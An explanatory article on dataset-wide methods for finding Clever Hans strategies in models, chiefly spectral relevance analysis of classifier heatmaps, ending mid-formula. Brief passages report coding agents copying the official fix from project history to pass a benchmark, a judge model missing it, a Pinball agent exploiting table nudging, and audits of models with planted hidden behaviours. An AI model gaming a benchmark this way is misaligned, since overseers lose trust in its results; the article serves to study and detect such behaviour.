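# Finding Unanticipated Model Strategies Across Whole Datasets

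## Finding strategies that nobody thought to test for

A model's strategy is the set of cues or steps it relies on to produce its output for some group of inputs. One model can have several strategies. An image classifier, a program trained to name what a picture shows, may recognise some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that averaging over all the ship pictures hides these differences, because the average shows only that the middle of the frame is important. Nobody chooses these strategies. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of examples, so the model can come to rely on any cue that produces matching answers.

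Since 2019 researchers have developed methods for finding unanticipated model strategies across whole datasets. These methods compare explanations, internal activations, errors or recorded actions over thousands of inputs, then pass a short list of suspicious patterns to a person or another model to check. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. By 2026 researchers had also applied the approach to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to the software agents that developers build from them.

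The strategies that cause the most worry are named after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that the horse succeeded only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. It got 50 of 56 answers right with the questioner in view and 2 of 35 without, because it relied on small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture to know when to stop tapping.

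A Clever Hans strategy gets right answers by using a cue unrelated to the intended task, as when a classifier recognises horse photographs by a source tag in the corner. Other research communities use the terms "shortcut learning" or "spurious correlations" for much the same thing.

### Why a good test score leaves the question open

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which they set aside from the dataset before training. This test detects a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it misses a Clever Hans strategy if the held-out data contains the same cue as the training data.

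Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show horses, and a watermark appears on 98% of the horse pictures and 2% of the others. A classifier that detects only the watermark scores 98% on the training data and about 98% on the held-out data. A classifier that looks for the animal might score 95%, since horses are harder to detect than watermarks. Anyone choosing between them on accuracy would pick the watermark detector, and a larger held-out set from the same source would only make the 98% estimate more precise. But on pictures from a source where watermarks are unrelated to horses, the watermark detector does no better than chance.

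In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that validation and test sets frequently contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, and that neural networks tend to use the simplest of several predictive cues. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that relied on markers identifying the hospital an X-ray came from. The markers helped predict pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others.

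Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They simulated the early phase of a pandemic, when images of the new disease are scarce, by merging 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, none showing COVID-19, with 535 images from a public COVID-19 collection on GitHub. They then trained a classifier on top of an existing medical image model to detect COVID-19. It reached 88.6% accuracy on test data, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every older image correctly, but it flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images in the GitHub collection as positive, which made it unusable for diagnosis.

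The same team examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares product photographs pixel by pixel. It missed 4% of defects on the test data, but 26% after the researchers switched to a smoother way of resizing the photographs. The new pictures were better quality, but the detector had relied on fine-grained detail that the smoother resizing removed.

### Testing a hypothesis and discovering one

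Anyone who thought to split the X-ray results by source could have found the fault quickly. To test for a cue like this, somebody has to suspect it, obtain inputs with and without it, and compare the model's behaviour on them. Testing usually requires labels too, in this case a record of where each image came from.

Kauffmann and colleagues used an explanation method that scores pairs of image regions by how much they contribute to the similarity the underlying model computes between two X-rays. For pairs of COVID-positive images, the high scores fell on written annotations that appeared in both. The analysis used no record of the images' sources and no prior guess about annotations. Its results suggested that the model relied on them, a hypothesis that ordinary tests could then check.

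Asking a capable model to look for anything suspicious may not replace discovery, because the model can miss a form of cheating that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports an example from a benchmark where AI agents must repair known software faults. Some agents had listed the project's recorded changes, found the official repair among them and copied it. The researchers showed one such action to a language model acting as judge, which rated it a routine step of investigation. The judge recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. This evidence comes from one action and one judge, and stronger judges may do better.

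Lapuschkin and colleagues call their method "semi-automated", and the word fits most of the work that followed. Software computes an explanation for every input, sorts the explanations into groups, and picks out the groups that stand apart. A person then looks at a few members of each group, describes what they have in common, and decides whether the cue is legitimate. No algorithm can make that last decision from the data alone, because the data do not specify the intended task. For example, whether a ship detector may rely on the surrounding water depends on whether it will be used on ships in dry dock. Some later methods use a language model to do the describing and checking, but a person still has to specify what the model under study was meant to do.

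### The four steps

The methods differ in their machinery but follow a common order.

1. Represent each input as a list of numbers. Sometimes the list is a heatmap, which gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the output. Often it is an embedding, a list that a neural network computes so that similar inputs end up with similar numbers. One can think of an embedding as a position on a map with very many dimensions (Zhong and colleagues use 3,072 for a short summary of an agent's action), on which two photographs of snowy streets lie close together and a photograph of a kitchen lies far away.
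2. Group the representations or contrast them. Clustering algorithms do the grouping without any labels. A simple one guesses a few centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Contrasting means laying two populations on the same map, say the actions of two different models, and looking for places where one is dense and the other sparse.
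3. Show a reviewer a few candidates, in order of some score such as size, error rate or distinctiveness. A candidate is any group, pattern or description that a method proposes and that nobody has yet confirmed.
4. Confirm each candidate, either by intervention or on new data. An intervention changes the suspected cue and leaves the rest of the input alone. When Kauffmann and colleagues suspected that the general-purpose image model CLIP relied on printed logos to recognise garbage trucks, they pasted a logo onto every truck picture, and accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

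The choice made in the first step limits what the later steps can find. An embedding of picture content groups all the snow scenes together whether or not the classifier uses the snow. Heatmaps can group pictures that have nothing in common except that the classifier relied on the lower left corner of each.

The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because a tidy group of pictures already looks like a finding. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return exactly the other 10%, and a reviewer who sees only those pictures wrongly concludes that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. Testing the classifier on new pictures of zebras with people would expose the mistake. Johnson,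 Cabrera and colleagues (2023) built their study around this check in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. People wrote a description of each group, and the researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a new sample of images that fit the description.

Language model agents complicate the order a little. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It writes a command, a program carries out the command, and the result goes back into the model's input before it writes the next one. Some agents act as investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave one a chat connection to a target model, let it write 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of questions and notes, and then required ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. Such an investigator can propose a pattern, test it and revise it within minutes, so it repeats the four steps many times on small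 batches, whereas a clustering method goes through them once on the whole dataset. Other agents are the object of study, and the input to the first step is then a trajectory, the recorded sequence of actions an agent took on one task.

### Measuring how much a method finds

Two measures describe a method's list of candidates as a whole:

$$\text{discovery rate}=\frac{\text{true strategies that the candidates cover}}{\text{all true strategies}}$$

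$$\text{false discovery rate}=\frac{\text{candidates that match nothing real}}{\text{all candidates}}$$

The discovery rate is what other fields call recall. Both fractions need a rule for when a candidate matches a true group, because a candidate is usually a set of inputs and rarely coincides exactly with one. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* uses two thresholds. A candidate belongs to a true group if a large enough share of its members lie inside that group. The true group counts as found if the candidates belonging to it together contain a large enough share of its members. So "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" together count as finding "zebras", while a method that returned only the zebras with people would lead the reviewer to too narrow a conclusion.

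Two further measures assess the order of the list, which matters when a reviewer won't read all of it. Precision-at-k is the share of the first *k* candidates that turn out to be real problems. Rank to first hit is the position of the first confirmed problem in the list. Zhong and colleagues prefer rank to first hit because their tool leaves judgement to a human and so produces no verdicts to score. It is a lenient measure, since a method that puts one real problem first and misses nine others still gets a perfect rank of 1.

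Checking candidates one at a time is enough to compute precision-at-k. With enough labour, researchers can also get the false discovery rate by collecting new data for every candidate and counting the failures. Comparing candidates with a list of known flaws takes less work, but it is unreliable if the list is incomplete, because a candidate that matches no known flaw may match an unknown one. Recall is harder to measure because the strategies a method missed are not among its candidates, so checking the candidates can't show how many it missed. It is also impossible to list and test every describable group of inputs in a real dataset.

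To get known answers, researchers usually train flaws or habits into a model on purpose and count how many a method recovers. Most recall figures for classifiers come from image models with planted flaws. AuditBench takes the same approach with language models, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Training a flaw into a model does not always work. A model trained on mislabelled pictures of elephants with people may still recognise elephants with people, and a method that then reports no such flaw is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore measured each behaviour over 50 test scenarios before treating it as a known answer. It is still unclear whether planted flaws are as easy to find as those that arise by accident, so recall figures may be too high or too low.

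### Two calculations

Suppose a model uses some strategy on 1% of 10,000 inputs, and a reviewer who knows nothing about it reads inputs in random order. The 100 relevant inputs divide the other 9,900 into 101 stretches, counting those before the first and after the last, and all the stretches have the same average length, 9,900/101 or about 98. The reviewer therefore meets the first relevant input after about 99 reads on average. Averages flatter the procedure, though. The chance that 50 reads miss the strategy entirely is

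$$\frac{9900}{10000}\times\frac{9899}{9999}\times\cdots\times\frac{9851}{9951}\approx 0.60,$$

and a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of meeting it even once must read nearly 300 inputs. Then there is the matter of noticing. A single photograph with a watermark is just a photograph with a watermark, and the pattern becomes visible only when several lie side by side.

Zhong and colleagues tested a very similar case. In a set of agent transcripts where 1.1% of actions were a known kind of cheating, someone reading actions at random would need to read 91 on average to find the first instance, compared with 4 when following the order their method suggested.

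The second calculation concerns false alarms. A method proposes 200 candidates, of which 10 are real. A reviewer's check passes 80% of the real ones and, by bad luck, 5% of the unreal ones. That gives 8 true findings. It also gives 9.5 false ones on average, since 5% of 190 is 9.5, so more than half of what the reviewer reports is wrong. With *π* for the share of candidates that are real, *p* for the chance that a real one passes and *α* for the chance that an unreal one passes, the false discovery rate among the findings is

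$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha+\pi p}=\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{0.95\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.8}\approx 0.54.$$

The 5% and the 54% are easy to confuse. The 5% is the chance that a given false candidate is reported, while the 54% is the share of reported findings that are false. The 54% is so much higher because few of the candidates were real to begin with. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* applies the same reasoning to medical research. Methods that search for unanticipated strategies are highly prone to false findings because they generate many candidates without good grounds for expecting any particular one.

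A second check on fresh data can remove most of the false findings. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent, 6.4 of the 8 true findings pass, along with only about 0.5 of the 9.5 false ones. The false discovery rate falls to 7%, but the share of real candidates discovered also falls, from 80% to 64%. Repeating the check on the original data doesn't help in this way, because a candidate that passed by chance will pass again.

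## Spectral relevance analysis: the horse and aeroplane classifiers

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a semi-automated method that clusters the heatmaps of all the images in a class. They believed it was the first method of its kind to cover a whole dataset. They tried it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer vision researchers had used for years to compare programs on 20 classes of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes.

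The experiment used two classifiers. The first was a deep neural network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet and the team trained further on PASCAL VOC, a much smaller collection of photographs. The second was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures local patterns in small patches of a picture, summarises the measurements over the whole picture and over seven parts of it, and applies a linear scoring rule to the summary. Average precision is high when a classifier scores the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The neural network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

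### Dividing a score among the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that divides a classifier's output score among the pixels of the input. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the score for "horse" on picture $\mathbf{x}$, and $R_p$ is the share that pixel $p$ receives, its relevance, then the shares must add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

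Positive relevance marks evidence for the class and negative relevance marks evidence against it.

The method starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Each neuron in a network adds up contributions from neurons in the layer below. Write $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of lower neuron $i$ to upper neuron $j$, typically the value of neuron $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. The backward rule splits the relevance of each upper neuron in proportion to these contributions, and each lower neuron collects its shares from all the neurons above it:

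$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Suppose a tiny network gives a three-pixel picture a horse score of 10. Neuron A contributed 6 and neuron B contributed 4, so their relevances are 6 and 4. The first and second pixels contributed 1 and 2 to neuron A's value, so they receive one third and two thirds of its relevance, which is 2 and 4. The second and third pixels contributed 3 and 1 to neuron B's value, so they receive 3 and 1. The three pixels end up with relevances of 2, 7 and 1, which still add up to 10.

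The plain rule can produce very large relevance values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4 sum to 1, so the two lower neurons would receive 5 times and −4 times the upper neuron's relevance. These multiples grow as the sum approaches zero. One remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator, which loses a little relevance. For the neural network image classifier, the team instead treated positive and negative contributions separately, so that the positive ones shared twice the upper neuron's relevance and the negative ones shared minus one times it. The Fisher vector classifier's measurements describe patches, so the team also had to spread each measurement's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch, which made this classifier's heatmaps coarser.

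The sum condition doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because dividing the score equally among all the pixels would satisfy it and explain nothing. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) give better evidence in *Analyzing Classifiers* that the heatmaps follow the classifier's actual behaviour. They randomly altered regions of a picture one after another, and the Fisher vector classifier's score fell faster when they began with the most relevant regions than when they went in random order. Even a faithful heatmap shows only where a cue is, so a person still has to look at the lower left corner of the photograph and recognise a copyright tag.

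### From heatmaps to clusters

Photographs come in different shapes, so the next step is to give their heatmaps the same dimensions. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each heatmap and summed the relevance within each cell, which turned it into a list of 400 numbers. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave much the same results. This step can also be adapted to other kinds of image. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes reducing brain scans and their heatmaps to a resolution of 2 mm before clustering them.

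The team then built a graph for each class, with one point per heatmap and a link between two heatmaps if either was among the other's *k* nearest neighbours. They set *k* to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, which is about 6 for a class of 300 pictures. The affinity matrix $W$ records the links, with $w_{ij}=1$ for a linked pair and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $D$, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-W$.

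The Laplacian is useful because of an identity. Assign any number $v_i$ to each heatmap, and

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}L\,\mathbf{v}=\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

The sum on the right-hand side is small when linked heatmaps have similar numbers. An eigenvector of $L$ is an assignment that $L$ only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length one, the sum equals the eigenvalue. Giving every heatmap the same number makes the sum zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. A second eigenvalue of 0 requires an assignment in which some numbers differ but linked heatmaps always have the same number. This is possible only if the graph splits into two parts with no links between them.

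Take six heatmaps. In heatmaps 1 to 3 the relevance lies on a tag in the corner, and in heatmaps 4 to 6 it lies on a horse's head. With *k* = 2, each heatmap links to the other two in its group, and the Laplacian is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1&0&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0&0\\-1&-1&2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&2&-1&-1\\0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&0&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros correspond to the two groups. The eigenvalues then jump to 3 because any further eigenvector must assign different numbers to tightly linked heatmaps in the same group.

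Real heatmaps rarely separate this cleanly. If heatmap 3 also resembles heatmap 4, a link joins them and the graph is in one piece. Only one eigenvalue is then exactly 0, but the second smallest is still close to 0.

| Links among the six heatmaps | Eigenvalues | Clusters before the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of three | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| The same groups, joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2 |
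| Every heatmap linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |

The jump after the small eigenvalues is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it estimates the number of clusters. We can also use the eigenvectors to assign heatmaps to clusters. In the joined graph, the second eigenvector gives the six heatmaps values in the proportions 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can split at zero. For the real data, the team used a normalised Laplacian, which makes classes with different numbers of pictures comparable.

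The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a jump. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), which supplied the team's settings, warns that the eigengap works well for pronounced clusters but gives ambiguous results for ambiguous data. Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated a demonstration of this with points drawn from four bell curves. When the curves were narrow, four eigenvalues were exactly 0. With moderate overlap, the gap still came after the fourth eigenvalue, and with heavy overlap there was no clear gap.

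The choice of *k* also sets a minimum group size. If every heatmap must link to six others, a group of six or fewer can't be separate from the rest, because each member must link to at least one heatmap outside the group.

Finally, a person examines the few resulting clusters. They can also use an optional plot made with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It places similar heatmaps near one another, and the reviewer can look at the picture corresponding to each point.

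### The horse classifier

The Fisher vector classifier's fault on horses was already known before anyone clustered its heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found it in 2016 by reading heatmaps one at a time. In one horse picture, almost all the relevance lay in the bottom left corner, where a close look revealed a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, all from the same horse-themed online image collection. Researchers had used the dataset, PASCAL VOC, as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

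When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector heatmaps for "horse", the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Inspection of the clusters gave four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting the tag in upright pictures;
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
- detecting the tag in wide pictures.

The neural network's heatmaps for the same class formed a single connected cloud, with the largest gap after the first eigenvalue. The photographs themselves also formed a single cloud. A tag covers few pixels, so two tagged photographs look no more alike than any other two, but their heatmaps agree strongly. This is good evidence for clustering explanations rather than inputs. The people who described the clusters already knew about the tag, although the paper says its summary of the four strategies was obtained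 "without any human interaction".

Two interventions confirmed the strategy. Editing the tag out of a horse picture made the Fisher vector classifier miss the horse, while the neural network's score barely changed. The team also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it, but detected one after they pasted the tag into the corner.

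These edits involved a handful of pictures, so the team also compared groups of horse photographs from the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged photographs than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the neural network. The same comparison for hurdles was harder to interpret, because both classifiers seemed to do better when a hurdle was present, and a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump also has a tall, narrow outline. The neural network's heatmaps put the relevance on the horse and the rider's knees, not on the hurdle, so the team concluded that only the Fisher vector classifier used hurdles. That is plausible, but it rests on the heatmaps, and the team reports no test in which they edited the hurdles out, as they had done with the tag.

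SpRAy also gave an order in which to examine the classes. The team ranked all 20 by their second eigenvalue, because a small one suggests separate clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the smallest value and "boat" the next smallest, with a noticeable jump to "car" in third place. The boat heatmaps showed relevance on the water and often negative relevance on the boats, which blocked the view of the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Comparing the two classifiers' average precision would instead have directed a reviewer to classes such as "bird" (45.9% against 80.8%), where the Fisher vector classifier was simply worse.

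### The aeroplane classifier

SpRAy's first finding concerned the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two models. Spectral analysis of its heatmaps for "aeroplane" showed unusually large gaps among the smallest eigenvalues. One small cluster contained pictures of planes against blue sky in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image.

Those edges were an artefact of how the images were prepared. The network accepts only square inputs, so the team shrank each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels, then padded it to a square by repeating the outermost pixels. This gave a wide photograph of a plane in flight smooth blue bands above and below. The network had learned to associate these bands with aeroplanes.

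Neither reading heatmaps for all 20 classes nor averaging relevance over each class had exposed this. In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues had measured, for each class, the ratio of the average relevance of pixels outside the labelled object to that of pixels inside it. A high ratio meant that the classifier relied heavily on surroundings. The neural network's ratio for "aeroplane" was 0.09, the lowest of the 20 classes, so this measure gave the least reason to check that class. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for "horse" was 0.40, the eighth highest of the 20. Both faults affected only part of a class, and the class averages showed little sign of either.

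Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the suspicion about padding by making the aeroplane pictures square in five other ways. They mirrored the picture's content at the edges, cropped the picture instead of padding it, or padded it with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, with noise lowering it most and sky blue only slightly. This fits a network that uses smooth, sky-like borders as evidence of an aeroplane.

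They then ran the reverse test on pictures without an aeroplane, and plain borders of a fitting colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which need it at the sides. The team thinks this is because a photographer who tilts the camera up at a plane usually leaves the ground and rooftops out of the frame, so the top and bottom edges of the picture tend to be empty.

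There is therefore strong evidence that the padding influences the score. Its importance is less clear, because the experiments measured the average change in the score, not how many pictures changed class. The low ratio of 0.09 suggests that the network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself in most aeroplane pictures. The team agreed, but warned that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false detections.

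### The Pinball agent

The same paper examined neural networks that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error, with the game's score as the reward. The Pinball network outscored human players. The discovery came from reading its heatmaps, before any clustering. Relevance was concentrated on the ball and a few scoring switches, with none on the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play.

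The team then watched the corresponding stretches of play. The network steered the ball by nudging the table and never used the flippers. It kept the nudges just below the level that triggers a tilt penalty. It first sent the ball through a switch at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, then moved the ball to the left and sent it back and forth through another switch for as long as it could. This much shaking would probably end the turn on a real pinball table, but it broke no rule in the video game. Whether to call it cheating depends on what the designers wanted from the network beyond a high score.

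Afterwards, the team clustered heatmaps from 941 moments in about 95 seconds of recorded play and found three main clusters. One covered the opening phase at the top right, which took about 30% of the time. The other two covered the phase at the left, one when the ball was high and the other when it was low. In a similar recording of Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the heatmaps separated early play from the late phase, when the network had opened a tunnel and kept the ball bouncing above the wall. In both games, the raw video frames formed many more small clusters.

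The clustering divided a game into phases without anyone labelling them, which would be useful with thousands of hours of recordings. It revealed no tricks beyond the one already found, and the evidence comes from one recorded session per game.

### How much the method discovers

The aeroplane classifier's reliance on image borders is the one clear case in the published record of a fault that SpRAy exposed and manual reading had missed. The horse classifier's reliance on a tag and the boat classifier's reliance on water were already known. Finding them again shows that the clusters can contain a real fault, but the people interpreting those clusters knew what to look for.

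These results do not give a discovery rate, because nobody had planted faults in the two classifiers and the number of strategies SpRAy missed is therefore unknown. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked 20 classes for each classifier and described a few of them at length, but they do not report how many clusters they inspected or how many turned out to be harmless, so a false discovery rate cannot be calculated either. The comparison with manual reading is also informal, since the same team did both and does not report how many heatmaps they read or how long they spent. Twenty classes are also few enough to go through by hand. Only later work extended the method to ImageNet and tested whether heatmaps help people who do not know which cue to look for.

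The Fisher vector classifier had a second fault. When classifying aeroplanes, it responded to empty background in the upper part of the picture, especially the upper left. The team noticed this by closely inspecting the t-SNE plot. The fault was much less apparent in the eigenvalues, so a reviewer who skipped the optional plot could have missed it.

Clusters and strategies do not match one to one, either. The tag produced two clusters, one for upright and one for wide pictures, and the Pinball network's single trick of shuttling the ball also produced two. This is probably because the method compares heatmaps cell by cell. If two heatmaps each have one unit of relevance in a single cell, the distance between them is 0 when the cells match and √2 when they differ, whether the cells are neighbours or at opposite corners. A tag that lands in a different cell after resizing therefore looks like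 a different strategy. If the tag could appear anywhere, the tagged pictures would be no closer to one another than to the rest, and might form no cluster. Conversely, the method would group two unrelated cues that occupy the same corner.

The eigengap indicates variety among heatmaps, so it would miss a classifier that relied on a misleading cue in the same place in every picture. Whatever the grid, that classifier would produce uniform heatmaps, a single cluster and the same kind of spectrum as a sound classifier. A person would have to inspect the cluster to recognise the problem.

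Delzer and Bender independently tested SpRAy on known misleading cues. They trained classifiers on nine versions of five datasets, each version with one such cue, and used SpRAy to work out which pictures contained it. To make the results depend less on a cue's position, they could take relevance from the network's later layers, where cues that overlap in the picture may occupy separate channels. For four of the nine versions, they found no usable grouping, even when they drew the clusters by hand. Both versions in which the cue was a person's gender failed, as expected for a cue spread over beard, hair, chin and make-up. One of the two versions with a watermark in a fixed corner also failed, so a fixed position doesn't guarantee success.

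These results are not quite a discovery rate of five in nine, because Delzer and Bender needed labels accurate enough to repair the classifier, which is a stricter requirement than noticing that something is wrong. They also made the task hard on purpose. In eight of the nine versions, the rarest combination of class and cue made up only 1% of the pictures, or 8 of the 800 used for training. But the test was easier in another way, because they knew the cue in advance and could adjust the layer, the number of eigenvectors and the clustering algorithm until the groups looked right. Some of the successful datasets needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not know the cue could have reached the same result.

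## Clustering explanations on ImageNet, and a test with unknown cues

A person can look through the eigenvalues of 20 classes and decide which classes to examine more closely. ImageNet's main benchmark has 1,000 classes and over a million photographs, so examining all of it requires software to select which classes to look at first. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended spectral relevance analysis to this scale and applied it to VGG-16, a standard image classifier with published weights. It kept the first stages of the method and replaced the inspection of eigengaps with a single score for each class.

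### Ranking a thousand classes

The eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian give every heatmap a short list of coordinates, one from each eigenvector. Anders and colleagues clustered these coordinates several times, asking for a different number of clusters each time, and measured how cleanly the clusters separated. The measure comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method that compares two kinds of scatter:

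$$S^{(w)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x\in C_k}(x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^{\top},\qquad S^{(b)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}$$

Here $x$ stands for the coordinates of one heatmap, $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the heatmaps. The first scatter is small when heatmaps lie close to the centre of their own cluster, and the second is large when the cluster centres lie far apart. Fisher's method finds the directions in which the second is largest relative to the first, and the ratio of the second to the first in those directions gives the separability of the clustering. The score for a class, $\tau$, is the average separability over all the clusterings tried.

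Suppose four heatmaps have one coordinate each, with values 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the clusters are {0, 1} and {9, 10}. The centres are 0.5 and 9.5, the scatter within clusters is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the scatter between them is 2 × 4.5² = 40.5, so the ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster scatter is 40.5. If the coordinates are 0, 1, 2 and 3, splitting them into {0, 1} and {2, 3} gives a ratio of only 2. A clustering algorithm set to produce two clusters will produce two in both cases, but the ratio is high only where there is a real gap.

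The team first tested the separability score on data with a known cue. It made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black. In each version, about a fifth of the pictures of one digit had a distinctive colour. The team trained one network per version, then coloured every validation picture to see how far accuracy fell from its usual 98–99%. Six of the ten networks had high scores. Five of those six fell below 30% accuracy, so they had clearly learned to use the colour. The sixth, for the digit 1, was less affected than its score suggested. The test also missed the network for the digit 8, which had a score close to zero even though it often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

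Nobody knew in advance which ImageNet classes contained a Clever Hans cue, so the team checked the ranking by hand. They took the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 at random, and judged whether each contained a plausible cue. Within each group, they then calculated how well the score ranked classes with a cue above those without one. It did this well in the top 20 but little better than guessing in the other two groups, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a cue.

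Anders and colleagues conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator but that a low score guarantees nothing. The random sample is a reason to be more cautious about high scores. Its 63 classes could have any score, so a ranking that worked across the whole dataset should have worked there too. The result is imprecise because cues were rare in the sample. The team also made the judgements itself, based on "our subjective human understanding of the image content".

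### What the clusters contained

"Laptop" stood out in the ranking because many of its pictures were near copies. They showed the same computer-drawn laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, with a different pattern on each. In "garbage truck", one cluster shared a watermark in the bottom left corner. "Carton" had two cues at once: Chinese characters across the middle of the picture and a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right, which also turned up in other classes. A cluster in "mountain bike" had a grey border, and a cluster in "stole", a kind of shawl, showed mannequin heads.

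To show reviewers which clusters to look at in a high-scoring class, the team recomputed the score with each cluster left out and ranked the clusters by how much the score fell. For "swimming trunks", the top two of 32 clusters contained ordinary pictures of trunks. The third contained male upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but should not count as evidence of them. A reviewer who had checked only the first cluster would have missed this problem.

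The team describes about ten such cues in detail. As with the earlier study of horses and aeroplanes, it does not report how many harmless clusters it looked through to find them, so the false discovery rate is unknown. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) released three programs that other researchers can use to repeat the search. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the clusters in a web browser.

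### Suppressing a cue to test whether the model used it

A cluster of heatmaps suggests that a cue contributed to the model's answers, but it doesn't show how much those answers would change without the cue. Anders and colleagues developed two methods, which they call Class Artifact Compensation, to make a classifier ignore a cue. They intended both as repairs, but the methods can also test whether the model used a cue, because suppressing one it never used should make little difference to its answers.

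The augmentative version adds the cue to training pictures from every class, so the cue no longer predicts any one class, and then continues training the model. The team tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, using cues it could cut out of one photograph and paste into another. It also trained a control model for just as long on unaltered pictures, then pasted the cue into every validation picture and compared the two models.

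| Class and cue | Result with the cue in every validation picture |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle: outlines of the pieces | Control model's accuracy collapsed; the retrained model recovered to about 50% |
| Carton: Chinese characters | Retrained model did clearly better than the control |
| Stole: mannequin head | Retrained model did slightly better |
| Carton: watermark in Latin letters | Weak effect on both models |
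| Stole: rounded picture corners | Little effect on either model |
| Garbage truck: watermark | Little effect on either model |

The garbage truck result surprised the team because the watermark had formed a well-separated cluster and received high relevance, yet pasting it into other pictures hardly confused the classifier. A well-separated cluster can therefore point to a cue that has little effect on the classifier, and only an intervention shows how much a cue matters. Some of these watermarks are small and near the edge, and the team suggests that random cropping during training often removed the carton watermark. Kauffmann and colleagues tested logos on garbage trucks with a different model and found a drop of several points.

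The male upper bodies in "swimming trunks" look different in every picture, so there is no single image of the cue to cut and paste. For cues like this the team used the projective version, which needs no retraining. It works on the activations of one hidden layer, the numbers that the layer passes on to the next. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the activations of pictures with the cue from those of pictures without it, both from the same class. This gives a direction $v$ of length one that stands for the cue. The method then replaces each activation vector $x$ with

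$$h(x)=(I-vv^{\top})\,x+vv^{\top}z,$$

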